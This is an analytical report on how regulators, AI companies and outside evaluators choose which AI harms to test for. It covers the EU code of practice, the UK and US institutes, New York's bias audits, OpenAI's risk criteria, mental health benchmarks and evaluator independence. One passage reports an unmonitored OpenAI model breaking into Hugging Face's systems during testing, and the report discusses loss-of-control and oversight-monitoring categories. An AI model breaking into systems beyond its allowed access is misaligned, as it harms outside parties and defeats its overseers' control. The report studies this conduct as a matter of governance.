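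An explainer accompanying the draft gave a third reason. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from campaign groups and academics to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, quotes the drafters as wanting to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that all but one of the frameworks cited failed to address human rights and child abuse material in any meaningful way. If the list follows existing company practice, companies are likely to keep neglecting the harms they neglect now.

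The signatories overreached when they cited the list of hazards behind AILuminate as proof that makers of general-purpose models can identify such hazards. That list leaves out bias because of the test format, so the example partly supports the view that discrimination is harder to test in a model on its own.

### Lobbying over the code

Campaigners suspected that the legal argument was only part of the explanation. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, describes confidential papers that Google and Microsoft submitted to EU governments. Both companies asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. The March draft made it optional.

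This is stronger evidence than most allegations of capture have. The papers show that two companies with an interest in the outcome wanted this particular change, and the shared wording suggests that they coordinated or copied from a common source. But Google and Microsoft sent the papers to governments, and the report does not show that the papers influenced the drafters' decision. The drafters could also have reached their legal argument without help. Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture also requires evidence that the change went against the public interest, and whether it did depends largely on how well the other laws work.

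The report also documents unequal access. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part, and invited the companies that make models to separate workshops with the drafters. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. The roughly 350 other organisations submitted questions in advance through an app and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments during meetings. Sources told the researchers that the AI Office never circulated minutes of the company workshops, despite committing to do so. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the March draft.

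Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers, which was true by headcount. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told the researchers that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some participants praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

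The companies could also refuse to sign the code, a power that fairer meetings would not have removed. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society representative told the researchers that without the companies' signatures the code would be "a joke". The US government also pressed the Commission, sending a letter in April 2025 that objected to the code, Euronews (2025) reported. A voluntary code gives the regulated companies a partial veto, and drafters may shorten the list of harms without being asked.

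Another complaint concerned the consultants who supported the drafting. Euronews (2025) reported in June that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were taking it to the European Ombudsman, alleging conflicts of interest. Wavestone, the lead firm, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another consortium member counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Euronews gave no evidence that the consultants' summaries changed the risk list, though summaries can influence what drafters notice.

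Industry was also divided. Hugging Face complained in March 2025 that the third draft had enshrined two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk. The company was on the invitation list for the workshops, but all four main categories remained.

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* in late June that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. The part of the code on discrimination became slightly stronger over the following weeks, though those companies may have obtained changes elsewhere.

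### The final list

The final *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), published in July, names four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also compile a wider list of possible systemic risks, drawing on examples that include sexual images of children and risks to non-discrimination, privacy and public mental health. They then analyse these risks and decide which are systemic.

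The code applies the capability test again at this stage. It treats being specific to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, and dependence on reach as only a contributing one. A company that shares the drafters' interpretation can therefore put discrimination on its list and remove it at the next step, which it cannot do with the four named risks. Some discrimination also falls under manipulation, whose description covers exploitation based on protected characteristics such as race or sex.

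The code therefore still gives discrimination some weight, but how much now depends on each company's judgement. No text ranks the four named risks. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each risk they identify and may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

### The British institute's change of name

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the institute's areas of testing included AI's effects on society. On 11 February 2025 the UK joined the US in declining to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute and said that its work would not change.

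Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The letter also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the interior ministry. Kyle's main reasons were that the capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months and that the change matched what the public expected of such an institute. The letter cites no survey to support the claim about public expectations.

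Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, objected to the explicit exclusion of bias from the UK AI Security Institute's remit. He said the narrower remit could leave a range of harms unaddressed, including some it had publicly committed to tackling, and that it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with them.

Kyle wrote in his letter that his department, rather than the institute, would deal with bias and free speech. It would do so through its work on AI assurance (ways to check that AI systems are trustworthy) and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for projects that reduce bias. A specialist testing body cannot cover everything, and Britain already had equality law and regulators to enforce it. But the competition had opened in 2023 with up to £400,000 in grants, while the institute's budget runs to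 tens of millions of pounds a year. A grant to reduce bias in a particular product also doesn't replace a government team that tests the most advanced models before release. Parliament could have asked which models the department would test for bias, how often, and what would happen if they failed.

Fraud and child sexual abuse are on the institute's list because they are crimes. Neither is a conventional threat to national security, so the word "security" does not by itself explain the choice of harms. Unlawful discrimination, by contrast, is mostly a matter for civil courts in Britain. Britain and the EU both said they were focusing on serious risks, but the EU code mentions sexual images of children only among the examples for its wider list.

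### The American centre's three names

The US AI Safety Institute began under President Biden as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST also ran a consortium of outside researchers to support the institute. In March 2025, two months after President Trump took office, Wired magazine reported that NIST had sent these researchers a new agreement. The new agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills members should contribute, and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". The earlier version had encouraged work on models that discriminate by race, gender, age or wealth.

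In June 2025 the Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for far too long. The department told the centre to focus its national security evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also asked the centre to compare American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries and look for malign foreign influence.

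"Demonstrable" poorly describes the difference between the harms on that list and those left off. Researchers can demonstrate discrimination in existing systems, as they did with the American health algorithm that passed over many sicker Black patients, but nobody can demonstrate the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack in the same way. The department may have meant that evaluators can show a model has a dangerous capability, but they can also show that a model treats two equally qualified applicants differently. The list makes more sense as a choice of national security over other concerns. A government is entitled to make that choice, but calling the harms "demonstrable" makes it look as if the choice follows from the evidence.

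The centre soon tested for another harm that reflected the administration's priorities. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Alongside security tests, it measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and reported that they did so four times as often as the American models it compared them with. Testing for propaganda from a foreign state is reasonable, but a government that tested for political slant only when it came from a rival country would be choosing its categories by who benefits.

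By 2026 outsiders could no longer see much of what the centre tested. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The framework dates from August, and news reports said it tested models' hacking ability. The government has not published it, and The Information reported in early November that officials were declining to release details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

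If the news reports are right, the framework gives nearly all its weight to hacking and little or none to discrimination, self-harm or even biological weapons. There may be good reasons for this, since hacking is comparatively easy to test for and officials may cover other harms under separate agreements. But without the framework's text, outsiders can't tell whether officials left out a harm because they thought it minor, because another agency tests for it, or because a company objected.

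The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, cited two anonymous former government officials who said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The head of NIST was filling in as director, after one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months.

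Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicise the centre's decisions, or that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The centre needs the money, as it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, has asked policymakers to give the centre more support.

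The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. The reporting line is evidence that the White House could influence the centre's work, but nobody has yet shown that it used the reporting line to change a test or suppress a result. This would be much easier to check if the centre resumed publishing.

### Who counts in New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that they use the tools. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

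The broader bill that council members introduced in 2020 would have had auditors assess whether a tool was likely to comply with employment discrimination law, including the city's human rights law, which protects people on grounds such as age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The version that passed requires auditors to test only for effects by sex, race and ethnicity. Before the law took effect, the Center for Democracy and Technology objected that this left out disabled and older workers, among others.

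The law takes its groups from a form that larger American employers already use to report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff to the federal government. This gave auditors ready-made categories and often some data. Few employers hold comparable records on applicants' disabilities, and disabilities vary so much that one selection rate for all disabled people could hide serious problems. The difficulty of measurement is a plausible reason for the law to omit disability, but a weaker reason for it to omit age, which is easier to record and count.

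The main calculation, the *impact ratio*, is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Auditors calculate these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. They may omit the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids meaningless statistics but can remove small minorities from the comparison.

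An audit can show no disparity even when a tool discriminates severely against a group that the law does not require the audit to measure. Suppose a tool advances half of the applicants under 50 and a tenth of those over 50. If both age groups have the same mix of sexes and races, and the tool treats sexes and races alike, every impact ratio is exactly 1. City officials point out that other anti-discrimination laws still apply, so an older applicant could sue. But the applicant would first have to suspect the tool, and the published audit would not reveal the problem.

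The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose audit reveals a very low ratio may keep using the tool, as long as the employer publishes the result and complies with other laws. The audit prevents harm only if embarrassment, a lawsuit or conscience leads the employer to make changes.

In practice, few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Employers decide for themselves whether the rules cover their tools, and an outsider cannot tell an employer who is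 exempt from one who is ignoring the law.

In December 2025, the New York state comptroller published a report on the city's enforcement. The city agency had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Even when a law deals only with discrimination, the problem can get little attention in practice if employers decide whether the law applies to them and the city waits for complaints.

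### Sequence, reasons and motive

Documents are most useful for testing the reasons officials give. One can treat the stated reason as a rule, apply it to every harm the officials might have considered, and see whether it produces their list. New York's choice of groups passes this test, since auditors count exactly the groups on the federal form. The American "demonstrable risks" fail it. The result for the EU's capability test is uncertain, because it depends on disputed evidence about whether discrimination and manipulation grow with a model's capabilities. Even a clear failure would not prove a hidden motive, since officials can sincerely hold a rule and apply it carelessly.

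The UK announcement came before the March draft of the EU code, so that draft cannot have prompted it. The timing fits a common influence on all three governments, such as the new American administration's hostility to AI regulation or a wider concern with competitiveness. But the governments gave different reasons and produced different lists, and officials can respond to the same political mood without giving in to a lobby.

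Motive is harder to establish, partly because the most relevant records are secret. The EU AI Office promised to keep the survey responses confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many participants wanted discrimination removed or compare what companies asked for with what they got. Leaks provide some of the missing information, but they reflect the interests of whoever went looking for it. Corporate Europe Observatory investigated and documented lobbying by technology companies. Its report does not cover whether groups worried about catastrophic risks also influenced the list, although some of them took part in the process.

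## How companies, benchmark makers and outside evaluators choose

For most of the harms on its wider list, the EU code leaves the companies that sign it to judge whether each one matters. Companies were making such judgements before the code existed, in published policies on which dangers they test for and what result would hold back a model. OpenAI has the clearest rule for choosing, and in 2025 used it to drop a harm it had tracked alongside biological weapons.

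### OpenAI's five criteria

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) covered four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Model autonomy included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research. Each category had four risk levels, and OpenAI promised to release a model only if, with safeguards in place, it rated "medium" or lower in every category. The company described the list as a minimal set of "tripwires" for the catastrophes it could reasonably envision, and admitted that its thresholds were speculative.

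The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), added a rule for what belongs on the list. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** Somebody can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** Tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. **Severe.** The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
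4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred.

Tracked categories are tested before every major release and have thresholds that trigger safeguards. Research categories, a second tier, get further study but have no thresholds.

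| Category | 2023 | 2025 | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| AI self-improvement | Part of model autonomy | Tracked | Plausible, net new and potentially irremediable |
| Self-replication | Part of model autonomy | Research | Account of the threat not yet mature |
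| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research | Companies cannot fully study them outside classified settings |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Does not fit the criteria |

Biological weapons easily meet OpenAI's criteria, because an engineered disease could kill thousands and OpenAI can test whether a model helps with each of five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Nuclear weapons are at least as severe, but they are in the second tier because the relevant knowledge is secret. This is a sensible account of what a company can test, but it also means that a harm's place on the list depends partly on who holds the information needed to measure it.

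OpenAI does not explain how the criteria apply to discrimination, but discrimination would probably not meet them. Employers rejected people unfairly long before 2021, a rejected applicant has not suffered a grave injury, and courts can order compensation. Someone could argue that AI makes discrimination possible on a new scale, but that would help only with the fourth criterion.

Applying the rule takes a lot of judgement, as the case of AI self-improvement shows. OpenAI tracks self-improvement because models might improve so quickly that people could no longer identify new dangers or keep control. Faster research would therefore lead to severe harm only through several further steps. This is a fair reason to test early, but persuasion also does its damage indirectly, and OpenAI did not make the same allowance for it.

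The rule also differs from ranking risks by expected harm, where a very large number of victims can make up for a mild injury or a low probability. A risk must meet every one of OpenAI's criteria to enter the top tier, so a slow, reparable harm to a hundred million people would be left out.

The people who apply the rule all answer to the company. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team behind this work in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also relax its own in that category, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

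### Why persuasion came off the list

In 2023 OpenAI treated persuasion by AI models as a serious risk. A model counted as "high" risk if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which could dramatically affect elections. A model counted as "critical" risk if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI thought such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

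Sixteen months later, OpenAI wrote that many of the problems with persuasion needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed, though it pointed to its definition of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) said the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would stop assessing models for persuasion risk before release.

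Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that one had to wonder whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models came close to posing them. The rest of OpenAI's document gives evidence against Bogen's suspicion, though it is a reasonable one about any company that sets its own thresholds. OpenAI wrote that its models would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and it still kept biology and cybersecurity on its list.

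An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. Persuasion is indeed ambiguous, because it can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which chatbots persuaded people to question conspiracy theories.

The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a weaker argument than it was in 2025. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These systems have therefore passed OpenAI's old "medium" level, which compared a model with an op-ed or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. The study does not establish that they match a country-wide change agent, the comparison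 for "high". But if OpenAI had kept the category and its original release rule, it would now have to decide whether they do, and a "high" rating would block release.

A second experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026), is more reassuring about secret manipulation. In this study of 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against participants' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

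Together the two studies suggest that the capability is strong but using it at scale is harder, because a propagandist would have to get millions of people to sit through what they could see was an argument. Still, a one-point shift could matter in a close election if it carried over from opinion on one policy to votes. The covert case also exposes a gap in OpenAI's solution. Monitoring can catch a customer who runs an influence campaign, but it doesn't protect against persuasion by the company that runs the chatbot.

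The best argument for excluding persuasion concerns severity, which is a dispute about values as much as evidence. OpenAI defines severe harm in terms of deaths, grave injuries and financial losses. A manipulated election may cause none of these in numbers that an analyst could attribute to a model, yet many people would consider it a catastrophe. Someone who accepts OpenAI's definition should accept that persuasion does not belong in the top tier on present evidence. That would not justify dropping pre-release persuasion tests, because they are inexpensive relative to the harm in dispute.

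Persuasion has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which explains how the company meets the EU code and a Californian law on advanced AI. For three of the code's four named risks, OpenAI estimates probability and severity and sets out three tiers of capability with examples. For the fourth, harmful manipulation, it gives no estimate or tiers. It says only that its approach is "exploratory" and that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI thus gave almost no weight to a category that the law had put back on the list. When announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for handling the most serious risks.

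That framework is due for revision because of a different danger. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and early evidence suggested that another model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would extend the framework and monitor its models far more closely during training. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Nobody had been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated the model's abilities, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Cybersecurity had been on the list since 2023, so even a top-tier category can get too little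 effort where it matters. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for its newest models, still used the same three tracked categories.

### The lists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind made the opposite decision about persuasion. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new category covers models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The framework already covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and the risk that a model might undermine human control. Both companies had access to much the same published research, which did not require either choice.

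Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been narrower. The October 2024 version set formal thresholds for CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research. It set none for cyber operations, which it kept under investigation, and left out persuasion because the company thought it did not yet understand the capability well enough, a criterion much like OpenAI's "measurable". Automated research has remained prominent and has its own section in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

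All three companies therefore give formal weight to biological weapons and automated AI research, and none has a threshold for discrimination. These are not three independent judgements. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria and that some of its reports parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI's governance framework also draws on a proposal for responsible scaling policies from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models. Copying a competitor's good idea is sensible, but it makes agreement among companies weaker evidence than it seems.

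### Mental health: deaths first, then tests

OpenAI made mental health a regular part of its testing without assessing it against the five criteria. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. A mother in Florida had brought a similar case against Character.AI, another chatbot company, in 2024.

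Two months after the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) published results from new tests of how its models handled mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that an update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. By February 2026 a Californian court had coordinated several cases into one proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described the litigation and announced tests that simulate long conversations with people in distress. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped to develop. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies.

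This looks like an effect of salience. The Raine lawsuit may well have sped up OpenAI's work on mental and emotional distress, but it cannot have started it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, nearly three weeks before the lawsuit, it said it was working on better benchmarks for such distress. Its April 2025 framework also mentioned research on users' emotional well-being. Earlier deaths and press reports could have influenced the work too.

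There is good evidence that evaluators have learned from the lawsuits. AILuminate had already included suicide and self-harm in 2024, but only in single-question tests. The lawsuits drew attention to conversations that lasted for months, in which a model could gradually reinforce somebody's despair or delusions. Evaluators who simulate long conversations are rightly responding to new information about how the harm happens.

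Models have also improved. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface, so they may have behaved somewhat differently in the apps most people used. The comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from new tests and how much from models getting better generally. Serious weaknesses remain. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research that found chatbots good at recognising distress but often poor at referring people to help.

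Salience better explains why this harm got such attention and others did not. A death can be reported with a name and a date, and the family can take the transcript to court. A job applicant turned down by a biased system seldom finds out, and there is no conversation for a newspaper to print. The risk of paying damages also gives a company a financial reason to look for the fault before a plaintiff's lawyer does. Most likely, tragedy and litigation raised the harm's priority, and clinical knowledge then shaped the tests. Both influences were useful, but a harm that leads to no press coverage or lawsuits will not get the same treatment.

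The new tests have less formal authority than those for weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts them in a chapter on health, separate from the Preparedness assessment. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) added MentalHealthBench to the same part of the document. The Preparedness thresholds that can hold back a release do not apply to these tests. OpenAI could still delay a model over a bad result, but its Preparedness framework does not commit it to doing so.

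Whether mental health belongs among the tracked categories depends on how deaths are counted. More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a chatbot that caused three additional deaths a year per million users would kill 3,000 people a year, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Nobody has established such a rate, and a chatbot may also prevent some suicides. But the definition does not require the deaths to happen together, and death is irremediable. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths, but it counts only deaths from "a single incident", so 3,000 separate suicides would not meet it.

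### How a benchmark and a scorecard weight harms

Companies can also rely on an outside benchmark for part of the choice. AILuminate's hazard list and grading rule are public, which is more than most companies disclose, but the benchmark treats twelve hazards equally, which can hide a bad result on one of them.

Suppose the reference models give bad answers to 2% of prompts on every hazard. A new system gives bad answers to 1% of prompts on eleven hazards and 10% on the twelfth, suicide and self-harm. With 1,000 prompts per hazard, it gives 110 bad answers on the first eleven and 100 on the last, or 1.75% of all 12,000. The limit for a "Good" grade is one and a half times the reference rate, or 3%, so the system passes overall even though its self-harm rate is more than three times the limit for that hazard. A buyer who reads only the overall grade will miss this. MLCommons could prevent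 this by capping the overall grade at one level above the worst hazard grade, but it would then have to defend letting a bad grade on defamation limit the overall grade as much as a bad grade on self-harm does.

The AI Safety Index grades companies instead of models. It comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks. The July 2025 edition sorted 33 indicators into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A panel of outside experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain.

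In a simple average of the six domains, current harms count for a sixth of the total. Existential safety counts for another sixth, and the domains for risk assessment and safety frameworks also deal largely with catastrophic dangers. A company that improved from a C to an A on current harms would raise its overall score by a third of a point on a four-point scale. The same improvement in each of the three domains most concerned with catastrophe would raise it by a full point. The panel assigns the grades within domains that the institute chooses.

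The scorecard reflects the institute's openly stated mission, and it is proper for a campaigning group to publish one that reflects its concerns. It would be a problem if a legislature or an investor treated the overall grade as a neutral measure of a company's safety. The domain grades are public, so anyone who cares more about current harms can calculate an average that gives them more weight.

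*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, covers harms that get little space in the Index. It measures whether chatbots support or undermine people's learning, relationships and health. It combines 809 metrics from 26 benchmarks, and the rankings of the ten models tested shifted with the weights. The results also show that a category on which all systems score alike has almost no influence on their order, whatever weight its maker assigns. The models differed by 38.6 percentage points in how often they avoided harmful behaviour, but by only 15.9 in how often they behaved helpfully. If the two scores are averaged equally, the first will usually decide the ranking.

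### Who pays outside evaluators, and who lets them in

In September 2026 the funding and independence of outside evaluators became a political issue. The White House wanted the industry to police itself, which raised the question of who would do the checking. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics also singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems.

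Some outside evaluators have personal connections to AI companies. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well placed to evaluate their models.

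METR's answer deals well with the charge that companies buy favourable results, but less well with the charge about effective altruism, which concerns shared beliefs and the choice of what to study. METR concentrates on whether AI systems can act autonomously and speed up AI research, which are the dangers many effective altruists fear most. That match alone does not prove capture. Government testing centres also concentrate on severe risks, which suggests the movement's money is not the whole explanation.

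The critics' two complaints, that an evaluator is soft on AI companies and that it exaggerates the danger of their products, also describe opposite mistakes. The same group could make both on different questions, but a critic should say which findings are too lenient and which too alarming.

In October, a month after the dispute, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls the access "employee-like" and says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff would work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), but it defines the categories of sensitive information that METR may have to redact.

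Anthropic also requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. The cultural capture that Kwak described can still develop when evaluators work every day beside the people they are assessing, but deep access is probably worth that risk as long as METR keeps publishing disagreements.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would have had little reason to publish that second judgment.

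When a company chooses its outside evaluators, it also chooses which harms they examine. Besides METR, Anthropic named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and said it was in early talks with Hugging Face, among others. It also gave Transluce access for the mental health tests. To get outside scrutiny of discrimination, a company would have to invite someone who studies it, and no rule requires it to. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but depended only on their goodwill.

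Redaction can affect some categories far more than others. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

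The stated reason is good, since publishing instructions for faster AI research could create the danger METR was assessing. But withholding the details also means the public must take much of what it is told about automated research on trust, and this is one of the few harms to which all three companies give formal weight. Evidence about mental health is much less useful to a competitor. Transluce released its simulated conversations, more than a million judgements of them and a template of the contract it had signed with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

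## Studies of industry influence on AI standards

The EU AI Act requires companies that sell "high-risk" AI systems, which include many tools used in hiring, education and the courts, to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act leaves open how much risk management is enough, so a committee of company employees, consultants, academics and campaigners is writing technical standards to define it. Campaigners and researchers investigating whether industry controls the committee have learned a fair amount about who takes part, but much less about their effect on the standards.

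### How the EU makes a harmonised standard

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, transparency and human oversight. It revised the request in 2025, after the EU's AI Act had passed. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, is drafting the standards.

The European Commission described the rest of the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Experts in JTC 21's working groups draft the text by consensus. CEN and CENELEC then open the draft to public comment, and national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR, vote on it. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Systems built to the standard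 are then legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament or a member state can still object to the citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw it.

Companies can choose not to follow a harmonised standard. But in practice, following one can be the only way to demonstrate compliance, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman's letter opening an inquiry in September 2025. Most makers of high-risk systems will also assess their own products, so the standard's wording will largely determine what they look for.

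The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025 but had cited none by February 2026. In June 2026, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the European draft on activity logging by AI systems had reached public comment and was not yet final. The studies of JTC 21 therefore examine a drafting process whose results nobody could yet compare with the Act.

### Where a harm gains or loses weight

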